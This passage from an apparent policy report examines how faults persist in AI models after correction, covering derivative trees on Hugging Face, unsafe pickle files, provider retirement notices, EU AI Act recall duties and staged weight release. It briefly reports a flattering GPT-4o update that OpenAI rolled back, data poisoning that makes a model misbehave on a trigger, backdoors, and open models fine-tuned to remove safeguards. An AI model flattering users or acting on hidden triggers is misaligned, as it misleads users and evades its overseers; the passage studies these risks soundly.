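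The problem extends beyond law to science. Gracia estimates that peS2o, a collection of scientific papers for training language models, contains about 12,200 retracted papers. For 79% of them, nothing in the collection mentions the retraction.

Gracia asked five models 59 questions about serious errors in EU law, without giving them any documents. Most answers gave neither the corrected nor the uncorrected text. Of the answers that gave one or the other, 45% gave the uncorrected text.

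When Gracia showed the models an original and its correction side by side, they chose the right version only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. When Gracia added the date of each version and marked which one was the correction, the four larger models were right in 99% to 100% of cases. A label in the prompt is therefore an effective external repair for these models, if someone knows that the correction exists. Labels in the training data might help every later model, but Gracia didn't test this.

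The evidence that the datasets cause the wrong answers is weaker. Gracia predicted that a model trained on a legal collection that includes EurlexResources would prefer the uncorrected passages more often than its base model did, but it didn't. The study also doesn't compare older models with their successors, so it shows how an error could return in a new generation but not how often this happens.

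Gracia co-founded a company that develops the measurement tool used in the study, and relied on Claude for all the main readings and judgments. One check of the search method for EU law failed, and the 95.5% figure depends on a rule that Gracia changed after that failure. The revised rule passed a new check, and the conclusion would change only if the estimate were very wrong.

### What a sound test would need

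None of these studies follows a known fault through a documented correction from one released model to the next. Such a study would require a fault that researchers had measured in the old model, the date the company changed its training to remove that fault, access to both models, and a comparison model that didn't get the fix.

The date matters because a successor may already be in training when the company finds the cause, as GPT-5.5 was when OpenAI found the source of the goblins. A fault in such a model doesn't show that the fix failed. Access to both models matters because last year's score may no longer be accurate for the old model. Researchers should test the two side by side and repeat the test on several days, since the order of OpenAI's models in Facchini's audit reversed within five weeks.

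The hardest part of the audit to get is the unfixed comparison, a copy of the new model trained without the correction. Suppose Heron, the invented model that confuses spoons, gives the wrong spoon in 20% of doses, and Heron 2, trained on corrected pharmacy leaflets, does so in 4%. The error rate has fallen by 16 percentage points. If another copy of Heron 2, trained on the uncorrected leaflets, made the mistake in 9% of doses, general progress would account for 11 of those points and the corrected leaflets for only 5.

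The company would need about 380 questions for each copy to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 4% and 9% at the usual 5% significance level. If the correction reduced a rarer fault from one answer in 1,000 to one in 2,000, it would need about 47,000 for each copy. The questions should all be different, and none should have been used in the repair. Repeating one question thousands of times gives a precise measurement for that question but little information about the rest.

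If training a second full-size model costs too much, the company could use small trial versions instead, or track a similar fault that it had not tried to fix, such as confusing milligrams with micrograms. If Heron 2 also made that mistake less often, some of its improvement with spoons was probably general too.

Outsiders can run many of these tests, but they need the company to disclose what it changed and when. OpenAI's experiment on beneficial traits included a comparison without the fix, though it used experimental models rather than successive releases. Among released models, the goblin case comes closest to a sound test, but OpenAI would still need counts from the first model trained entirely after its changes and from a version trained without those changes.

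## Measurements of flawed models that stay in use

An audit showing that a new model lacks an old fault doesn't help people who are still running the old model. Outsiders can observe some of this continued use for open-weight models, because developers publish most such models on public sites that count downloads and record which models were derived from which others. The largest of these sites had more than two million public models by the end of 2025, according to its owner, Hugging Face (2026).

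### Why a better successor leaves old copies unchanged

When a developer publishes a better open-weight model, the old files on other people's computers stay as they were. Corrected weights published under the old name reach only the programs that download the model again. Many programs keep a local copy, and some request one exact version. Hugging Face recommends requesting an exact version, which protects users from unexpected or malicious changes but also prevents them from receiving repairs.

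Derivatives multiply the number of files that need correcting. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, found 146 derivatives of Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, when they collected their data. People had made 18 of them directly from IBM's model, five by fine-tuning and 13 by quantization, which compresses a model by storing its weights less precisely. The other 128 descended from two of the fine-tuned versions.

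If IBM corrected a fault in Granite 3.1, none of the 146 derivatives would change automatically. Someone who had only compressed the model could compress the new one, which is fairly easy. Someone who had fine-tuned it would have to repeat the fine-tuning, or transfer it as Lin and colleagues did between versions of Llama, and then test the result. People who had built on a derivative might have to wait for its owner to update it. If half the owners at each step updated their models, and did so only after the model above theirs had changed, the correction would reach about 6% of the models four steps below IBM's.

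### Family trees of 1.86 million models

Laufer and colleagues collected data on all 1.86 million models then listed on Hugging Face. Uploaders can label a model's language, licence, task and parent model. The researchers used the parent labels to build family trees. Some trees were nearly 40 generations deep, but most derivatives were close to a heavily copied original.

To measure resemblance, they treated a model's labels as its DNA. They counted the terms in each set of labels, gave more weight to rare terms, and compared the resulting lists of numbers, a and b:

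similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

The result is 1 if two models have the same terms in the same proportions and 0 if they have no terms in common. Two other measures gave broadly similar results, and so did the text of the model cards, the descriptions that accompany most models. This part of the study covered only fine-tuned models, because merged models have more than one parent, which complicates the tree, and people seldom build further models on compressed ones.

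The researchers measured mutation, meaning a change of labels between parent and child, with

m = 1 − (number of values in common) / (number of different values in total).

If a parent model lists English, French and German, and its child lists French, German and Spanish, they share two of four languages, so m is 0.5. A model has only one licence, so for licences m is either 0 or 1. Licences changed in 15% of about 320,000 links between parent and child, and tasks changed in 23%.

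Models from the same family had more similar labels than models picked at random. But siblings, meaning models fine-tuned from the same parent, were on average more like each other than like the parent, whereas random mutation should produce the opposite pattern. If a label has two possible values and each child has a 20% chance of switching, a child matches its parent 80% of the time and two siblings match each other 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). If each child instead has an 80% chance of switching, siblings still match 68% of the time, but a child matches its parent only 20% of the time. So siblings can be more alike than parent and child if most of them change in the same direction.

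Many of the changes did have a direction. Derivatives tended to list fewer languages than their parents, and often only English. Licences tended to become less restrictive, sometimes in apparent breach of the parent's terms. The researchers could order the 20 most common licences in a way that matched the direction of 84% of the changes. They suggest market pressures and developers' habits are responsible, which fits Boudry and Friederich's point that people direct the changes in AI models. Some of the resemblance between siblings may come from software that fills in the same labels for all its users.

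An animal cannot reproduce after it dies, but people can fine-tune an old model years after its developer has replaced it. New models can therefore descend from a faulty one even after a sound successor exists.

These descendants may come with less information about the fault. On average, a parent's model card was about twice as long as its child's, and about 30% of derivatives had cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". If the company behind Heron, the invented model that confuses spoons, warned about tablespoons on the model's card, someone choosing a derivative might never see the warning.

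The study can't show how many derivatives inherited a fault, because Laufer and colleagues compared labels and descriptions rather than weights or answers. A compressed copy with hardly any labels may behave almost identically to its parent. The trees also leave out derivatives whose owners didn't name a parent and list different sizes of the same model as separate families, so they show only some of the places a fault could have spread.

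### A few models with many descendants

Cebrian (2026), in *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families*, used the same data to track one trait, the ability to work with images and text together. In biology, a founder effect occurs when a few individuals start a new population and their genes become common in it, whether or not those genes are useful. Cebrian found a similar pattern among fine-tuned models. Of those labelled as working with images and text, 94.5% had a parent with the same ability. Only 0.218% of the models fine-tuned from text generators had gained the ability.

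The three most popular parent models accounted for 48.9% of the fine-tuned models in which both parent and child worked with images and text. A fault in one of those three could have reached a large share of these fine-tuned models, so a developer with limited time would do well to test the most reused models first. But Cebrian tracked a label for what a model does, and a fault could be easier or harder to lose than that label. About 60% of the image-and-text models had no recorded parent, though some probably had an undeclared one.

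### Where 16,977 flagged models ended up

*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) looked for reuse of 16,977 Hugging Face models that the security company Protect AI had flagged as unsafe by January 2026. The researchers searched for the models' names in public code on GitHub and in web applications on Hugging Face, noted which of the GitHub projects also distributed software packages, and used parent labels to find derivatives.

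| Kind of reuse | Flagged models reused | Where they appeared |
|---|---:|---:|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 5,040 projects |
| Software packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages |
| Fine-tuned derivatives | 136 (0.8%) | 419 child models |
| Web applications on Hugging Face | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |

More than three quarters of the flagged models didn't appear in any of the GitHub code, so many may be doing little harm. The one that appeared most often was a tiny model that Hugging Face made for testing software, which is mostly how developers use it. But the search couldn't find private code or derivatives with no declared parent, so the true totals are probably higher.

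The most widely used model that wasn't made for testing was distilbert-student, which classifies text as positive or negative. People had downloaded it more than 655,000 times. Nguyen and colleagues found it in 449 GitHub projects and 82 web applications. They also traced 24 child models to it, and these had nearly 12,000 downloads. Users of the web applications probably wouldn't know which model they contained or that a scanner had flagged it.

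### Unsafe files and faulty behaviour

The flaw in distilbert-student concerns how a computer opens the file. Developers have long saved models with pickle, a Python tool whose files can contain instructions as well as numbers. Python runs those instructions as it opens the file, so a malicious file could steal passwords before anyone uses the model. A newer format, safetensors, stores the numbers without executable instructions.

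Developers can fix this flaw by saving the same weights in the newer format, which makes the file safer to open and does not change the model's answers. This conversion would not fix Heron's errors with spoons, because those errors come from the weights.

Harmful code and learned faults also pass to derivatives differently. Fine-tuning normally produces a new file, which needn't contain harmful code from the old one, but a learned fault stays in the weights unless the fine-tuning happens to change it. Only four of distilbert-student's 24 direct derivatives had moved to the newer format. The other 20 kept the old format, which leaves them open to the same kind of attack but doesn't prove that they contain harmful code.

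Nguyen and colleagues also examined how 1,156 Python files from 817 projects load flagged models. They found 553 places where a program loaded a model in a way that the model's flaw could affect. In 261 of these, the developer had left out or switched off an available protection against unsafe files. Another 272 used loading functions that offered no such protection. None of the common code patterns they found included a check that the model was genuine or safe. They caution that attackers can't always exploit a risky line of code.

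Protect AI's database also covers backdoors, hidden changes that make a model misbehave when it receives a particular input, but none of the 289 flagged models in this part of the study had one. The totals therefore measure how far unsafe files spread and are only indirect evidence about faulty behaviour. A model that gives wrong medical answers could reach people through the same packages and applications, but someone would have to ask it medical questions to find the fault, because no scanner could detect it by inspecting the file format.

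### A release that nobody can withdraw

Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had over 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face, or about 100,000 a day. OpenAI rolled back its flattering GPT-4o update after about five days in ChatGPT. In that time, gpt-oss-120b would gain another 500,000 downloads at the reported rate, and OpenAI couldn't take back any of the copies even if the law required a recall.

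Testing before release therefore matters more for an open-weight model than for one a company can withdraw. Bengio and colleagues note that before releasing its gpt-oss models, OpenAI fine-tuned versions of them to be harmful and reported that these versions didn't reach its threshold for high capability. That is useful evidence about the dangers OpenAI tested for, but an ordinary fault could still turn up after millions of downloads.

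Copies of open-weight models are also hard to track. Casper and colleagues point out that these models often go through several rounds of modification, sometimes in different countries, and that no company can monitor them all. OpenAI could count the ChatGPT users who still chose GPT-4o each day, but it has no equivalent count for gpt-oss-120b.

### What download counts show about older models

Available figures suggest that older models remain popular. Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* examines a snapshot of the 3,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, taken on July 9, 2026. The most downloaded was all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model from 2021 that turns sentences into lists of numbers so that a search engine can compare them. It had 255.4 million downloads, 9.1% of the sample's total. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026)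 reports that no model from 2026 had reached the top 25 by August, though new models have had less time to become established.

Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) found that people downloaded Meta's Llama 3.1 and 3.2, both released in 2024, more than 500 million times in 2025. The 200 most popular models account for 49.6% of all downloads from Hugging Face, while about half of the models there have fewer than 200 downloads each.

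But download counts don't show how many people use a model. Friedman explains that the site counts requests for files, many of which come from automated programs. A company that starts a fresh server for every software test may download the same model each time. Small, specialised models can also dominate the totals, as *The ATOM Report* (2026) warns, so a model can rank high without many people having conversations with it.

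Download counts can also miss much of a model's use. Suppose a clinic downloads Heron once and uses it to answer 200 questions a day. After three years, Heron will have given the clinic 219,000 answers. A software firm that downloads Heron 50 times a day for automated tests will have added nearly 55,000 downloads in the same period, none of them used to advise patients. If the firm stopped its tests, Heron would appear to be falling out of use even though the clinic used it as much as ever.

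To estimate the harm from an old fault, we would need to know how many answers the old copies still give, what share of the questions could trigger the fault, and how often it then appears. We can't infer the last two from a model's popularity. A model from 2021 may still be good at comparing sentences, and its age alone is not a reason to replace it.

### Do the risks of old models fade?

Many old faults will probably matter less over time, because people move to cheaper or better models and the harm from an irritating tone or an occasional wrong answer falls roughly in line with use. If nine tenths of an old model's users switch to models without the fault, and those who stay ask similar questions to those who left, about nine tenths of the bad answers should disappear. Laufer and colleagues found that the ten largest model family trees grew quickly and then levelled off, which suggests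 that developers eventually lose interest in making new derivatives. Nobody knows whether people stop using existing derivatives at a similar pace.

A model that stays the same can also become less dangerous as defences improve. An old model that finds security flaws in software becomes less useful to attackers once defenders have used newer models to find and fix the same flaws. Bengio and colleagues mention Big Sleep, a Google AI agent that reportedly helped stop an attempt to exploit a software flaw in 2025. Nguyen and colleagues found that many programs rely on the same few functions to load model files, so making those functions stricter could also protect people who still have old, unsafe files.

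A related argument is that an old model's risk should be judged against everything else people can get. If a newer open-weight model helps equally well with a cyberattack, deleting the old one would hardly slow an attacker down. This is a sensible way to judge one more copy of a common ability, but it can mislead if people apply it to each release in isolation. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up, even if each seems acceptable.

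These arguments are weaker when the thing at risk doesn't change. Updating a computer can close a security hole, but a child's body can't be changed to tolerate three times the right dose of a medicine. Heron's mistake will be as dangerous to each patient in ten years as it is now. Fewer patients may encounter it as other users stop using Heron, but that doesn't help a clinic that keeps using the old copy. Some answers even get worse over time, because a drug's recommended dose may change while the model's weights don't.

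Average use is an even poorer guide when some people use a model because of its fault. Suppose a million people use a model that will explain how to make a poison, and 100 of them chose it for that reason. The developer releases a safer successor, and after three years only 10,000 people still use the old model. Total use has fallen by 99%, but all 100 people who wanted the poison instructions may still be using it.

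Some people choose models because they lack safeguards. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in an update to the *International AI Safety Report*, found that modified open-weight image generators had become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The people who make this material have no reason to switch to a generator that refuses to produce it. Casper and colleagues report that others have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

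People who want what a developer removed from a model don't always find the old copy most useful. If a little fine-tuning can strip the successor's safeguards, they may prefer the successor because it is more capable. The old copy becomes most valuable to them when the correction lasts, for instance because the developer filtered dangerous material out of the successor's training data, even though such a correction also protects the successor's users.

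Old models could also affect people who never use them, because their answers can end up on web pages that developers later collect as training data. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which as few as 250 malicious documents made a model misbehave when given a specific prompt. If so few documents can have an effect, developers can't assume that a fault will disappear just because the training set is very large.

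That research is only indirect evidence about old models, because attackers write such documents to produce a particular response, whereas a faulty model's answers appear among many correct ones on the same subject. A few hundred pages that name the wrong spoon might have no effect on a model that has also read thousands of accurate medicine labels. They would be more worrying for a rare drug that few others write about. The goblins spread through answers that OpenAI itself had reused, so they don't show how often a fault returns through the public web. A developer can filter and test only for faults it knows about, and the people running the old copies may never have reported this one.

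## What provider policies and laws require for released models

People running an old model may never hear about a fault that its developer has already fixed elsewhere. Providers' policies mostly cover how much warning customers get before they lose a model, and include little about correcting the models customers keep. Some laws require corrections. The European Union's are detailed, but several have yet to take effect.

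### How much warning customers get

On October 29, 2026, Facchini collected the public documentation, policies and terms of use of the five companies in the audit, and of Together AI, which hosted the DeepSeek models. Facchini picked out 43 passages and sorted them by subject, such as notice periods or what a fixed model name guarantees. Nobody else repeated the sorting, but Facchini published a table with each passage's web address, so others can check it.

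| Company | Minimum notice for generally available models | Notice in a recent case |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months for GPT-4.1 |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months for the 2024 version of Mistral Large |
| Anthropic | 60 days | No case to compare |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks | Only the removal date is known, for DeepSeek-V3.1 |
| Google | None | 3.5 months for Gemini 2.0 Flash |

In these few cases, a company's promises did not reliably predict what it did. Google promises no minimum, yet it gave customers about ten days longer than OpenAI and Mistral did.

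OpenAI's mid-November list of retirements confirms the shorter notice. On October 14, the company announced that it would shut down GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o mini and the two later text snapshots of GPT-4o on January 14, 2027. Its policy allows less than six months' notice if safety or compliance requires it, but the list gives no reasons, so customers can't tell whether that exception applied. OpenAI did give six months' notice for GPT-5, o3 and GPT-5.1.

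OpenAI has also edited the policy. In August, it promised as much notice as reasonably possible if a safety problem forced an early retirement. By November, it had deleted that promise and moved image generators into a group that gets only three months' notice. On November 10, it gave three months' notice for gpt-image-2, which it had recommended in August to customers who were losing older image models. Its help pages can also be confusing, as in *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*, which lists GPT-4o as retired from ChatGPT and, further down, as available.

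Facchini found no contract that guarantees a particular model will stay the same. Anthropic's commitment to give 60 days' notice before retiring a model is in its documentation, which it can edit, and not in its commercial terms. Large customers may have privately negotiated better terms.

A faulty model could stay in use after its official retirement, because OpenAI offers some developers dedicated computing capacity on which they can keep running a model past its shutdown date. Anthropic, according to Facchini, has committed to preserving the weights of its retired models for as long as the company exists. Storage alone doesn't expose anyone to an old fault, but it makes a rollback possible and would let researchers test an old model beside its successor if Anthropic gave them access.

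### Changes behind an unchanged name

On October 8, 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, so customers who asked for the old model got different weights. Google announced the change in its changelog, but Facchini points out that a customer who looked only at the model's answers would not have known.

A redirect like this replaces a faulty model quickly, because it reaches even customers who never read notices, but it can also introduce a new fault. In Facchini's audit, the newer Gemini model favoured founders from elite universities more strongly than the one it replaced.

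A provider can also change a system while keeping the weights. Anthropic's Fable models were unavailable for nearly three weeks in the summer of 2026. On July 1, Anthropic brought Fable 5 back with the same weights and a new safety filter, so customers received the repair under the old model name. OpenAI warns that it changes its computing setup a few times a year, which can alter a model's output. Neither change breaks a promise to keep the weights fixed, but a customer's earlier test results may no longer be accurate.

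### Why stable models are harder to correct

The pharmacy chain that uses Heron, the invented model that confuses spoons, tested its whole website against one snapshot. The chain could no longer rely on those tests if the developer quietly changed the weights to fix the error, but Heron will keep giving wrong doses if the snapshot is left alone.

A longer notice period gives the chain's engineers more time to switch, but it can also expose customers to more wrong doses. Suppose the chain answers 500 questions a day for which "teaspoon" is right, and Heron writes "tablespoon" in 20% of the answers, giving 100 wrong doses a day. If the chain waits until the last day to switch, six months' notice means about 18,000 wrong doses, 60 days means 6,000 and two weeks means 1,400.

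The developer could reduce the conflict by offering a repaired snapshot beside the old one and telling customers exactly what was wrong. The chain would then know to test doses first, and could add a temporary instruction to its own prompt while it tested the rest. An ordinary retirement notice is much less useful for this. OpenAI's list includes each model's shutdown date and recommended replacement, but not its known faults. In August, OpenAI also labeled models "legacy" if they no longer received updates, and customers could keep using them until OpenAI retired them.

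For a fault as dangerous as Heron's, the developer should probably block questions about doses at once or shut the snapshot down early, which OpenAI's safety exception would allow. Waiting six months is fine for a harmless fault, such as a fondness for goblins.

### The duty to correct high-risk systems

Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, concern "high-risk" systems. These include many systems that help employers choose staff, and some that are part of regulated products such as medical devices. According to the European Commission's *Article 20*, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. The provider must also tell its distributors and, where applicable, the organisations that use the system. If the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider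 must investigate the cause and inform the authorities.

The duty applies only to breaches of the Act. Wrong doses would probably count as a breach, because the Act requires high-risk systems to be suitably accurate. The provider can choose how to correct the fault, so a filter that reliably stopped the wrong doses might be enough, even if the fault remained in the weights.

Withdrawal aims to stop further supply of a system. The Act defines a recall as any measure that aims to get a system back from the organisations using it, take it out of service or disable it. Because this definition is based on the measure's aim, a provider could carry out a recall and still leave some copies running.

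Article 20 does not apply yet. The EU signed an amending law on July 8, 2026, and EUR-Lex lists it as in force (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). The high-risk rules now start on December 2, 2027, or on August 2, 2028 for systems in regulated products, according to *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

Systems already on the market when the rules start get a further exemption. The Act covers them only if their designs change significantly after that, according to the amended text reproduced in *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, whether or not their designs change. Some guidance has older dates, such as a European Commission answer that puts the cut-off for existing systems at August 2, 2026.

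This exemption could discourage replacement. Suppose a company has used a recruitment tool since 2026 that runs on a model with a known fault. If the company does nothing, the tool stays outside most of the Act. If it moves the tool to a much better model in 2028, the authorities might treat this as a significant design change, and the company would have to make the whole tool comply. A small repair probably wouldn't have that effect. The exemption spares companies from redesigning every old system at once, but it is least helpful to people affected by tools that companies avoid changing.

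### Powers over general-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models such as GPT-5, which companies can build into many systems. Under *Article 93*, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, may ask a provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious EU-level risk that an official evaluation has found, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can first discuss the problem with the provider and make any promises the provider offers legally binding. Under the amended timetable, it has been able to use this power since August 2, 2026. A provider that ignores such a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

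The Commission is unlikely to use this power for a fault like Heron's, which endangers individual patients but may be too narrow to threaten the EU as a whole. A model that helped people make biological weapons would be a more likely target. If its weights were already public, the Commission could order a recall, but nobody could complete it.

Providers of general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to meet their obligations. The 2026 amendments did not move this deadline. GPT-4.1 and Meta's Llama 3.1 both qualify for the extra time, but OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4.1 almost seven months before the deadline. Most of the duties concern documentation and copyright, so a provider could meet them without changing a model's weights.

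### Who pays when a faulty model injures someone

A company may also correct a model to avoid paying for harm the model causes. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, lets people claim compensation for harm from a defective product without proving that the manufacturer was careless. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm and some damage to property and data, but not mere annoyance at a model's writing style.

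The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. Member states must write it into national law by that date. The July 2026 amending law changed the AI Act and two regulations on aviation and machinery, but not this date. Older products remain under the previous directive, from 1985.

The new directive explicitly treats software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's machine or the company's servers, and treats the developer as its manufacturer. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after it released the product. It loses this defence if the defect comes from an update under its control, or from the lack of an update that was needed for safety and that it could have supplied. The directive doesn't itself require updates, but a manufacturer that fails to supply a needed one may have to pay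 compensation for the resulting harm.

Releasing a better model does not by itself make the old one legally defective. This rule is reasonable because a company might otherwise hesitate to improve its products. A court could still find Heron defective if it gives wrong doses, whether or not Heron 2 exists, because people are entitled to expect correct ones.

Free and open-source software falls outside the directive if the developer makes or supplies it outside a commercial activity. A student who shares a model as a hobby should be exempt. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a company that gives away its weights and sells access to the same model through an API. Some open-weight licences also restrict what people may do with a model, so a court might not regard it as open-source. If a manufacturer builds exempt software into a product it sells, the manufacturer is liable for injuries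 the software causes.

### One fault, two copies

Suppose the company behind Heron releases it in March 2029, when all these rules apply. The pharmacy chain runs a dosing assistant on the hosted snapshot, and a clinic runs one on a derivative it fine-tuned to answer in Portuguese. Assume both assistants count as high-risk. The Act defines a provider as anyone who develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it into service under their own name, whether or not they charge for it. *Article 93 Power to request measures* reproduces this definition. The chain and the clinic are therefore probably the providers of their own assistants.

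| | Hosted snapshot | Downloaded derivative |
|---|---|---|
| What Heron's developer can do | Add a filter, offer repaired weights, redirect requests or shut the snapshot down | Publish repaired weights, warn users and remove the original file from its page |
| What the organisation using it can do | Change its prompt, switch models or close the assistant | Add a filter, repeat its fine-tuning on repaired weights or switch the assistant off |
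| Who must act under Article 20 | The pharmacy chain | The clinic |

The chain has the legal duty to correct the assistant but no access to the weights. It can instruct the model to give doses in millilitres, or stop using the model. The developer could fix the weights or withdraw the snapshot, but Article 20 doesn't apply to the developer unless it is also the provider of a high-risk system. Facchini identifies a similar gap in the Act, which requires providers to monitor high-risk systems throughout their life but sets no notice period for changes to the models inside them.

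If a child is injured, the developer may have to pay, because it still controlled the snapshot at the time and could have repaired or disabled it. The chain might share the liability because it built Heron into its own product.

If the clinic hears about the fault, it can act on its own copy the same afternoon. But suppose it has also given the derivative to 12 other clinics, and one of them has posted it online. As the provider, the first clinic has to warn the clinics it supplied and try to get them to stop using the model. It can't switch off their computers, and it doesn't know who downloaded the posted copy. The authorities can order a clinic to stop using a model only if they know the clinic has it.

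Compensation is also harder to predict here. The developer might argue that its free weights were exempt open-source software. The clinic might count as a manufacturer because it modified Heron substantially, but the directive protects a modifier if the defect is in a part the modification didn't affect. The confusion over spoons came from Heron, so the clinic could use this defence, though it is unclear what counts as an unaffected part when fine-tuning may change weights throughout the model. If both arguments succeeded, the child's family would have to rely on other law, such as a negligence claim against the clinic.

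### The case for releasing weights in stages

Since developers can't take back published weights, Casper and colleagues recommend that they increase access gradually. A developer could first offer the model to a small group of testers, then to the public through its own servers, and publish the weights only after watching how people use it. If a fault appears before the weights are published, the developer can still roll the model back.

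Developers can let customers fine-tune a hosted model to learn more about what people will do once they can modify the weights, which ordinary hosted use doesn't show. Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer using fine-tuning access as a trial would usually place few limits on the training data, because it wants to see realistic misuse. People planning misuse would then have little reason to disguise their data.

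How long the hosted stage should last depends partly on how rare the faults are. If a fault occurs independently in one in 10,000 conversations, the developer needs about 30,000 conversations for a 95% chance that it occurs at least once, since 1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95. For a fault that occurs in one in a million, the developer needs about three million. Someone also has to recognise the fault. OpenAI's trial users liked the flattering version of GPT-4o, so even a long trial could miss a serious problem if customers are satisfied.

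Casper and colleagues also discuss ways to share part of a model. In a split deployment, users run some layers on their own machines while the developer keeps the rest on its servers. The developer can then stop the service, but the constant communication slows the model down, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing layers. Another idea is to publish the weights in encrypted form, so that the model works only on inputs the developer has encrypted. Existing methods work only for models with tens of millions of weights, far fewer than a modern chatbot has.

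Delaying a release also keeps outside researchers from studying the model's weights. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek R1 with making independent safety research on a near-frontier model possible. A developer could reduce this problem by giving researchers early access under an agreement, but it would then be choosing who scrutinizes its model.

Three months of hosted use would probably have been enough for Heron, because millions of parents asking about cough syrup would have exposed the confusion over spoons. The clinic would then have started from repaired weights. But a fault that appears only after people fine-tune the model in Portuguese could easily have gone unnoticed at every stage.
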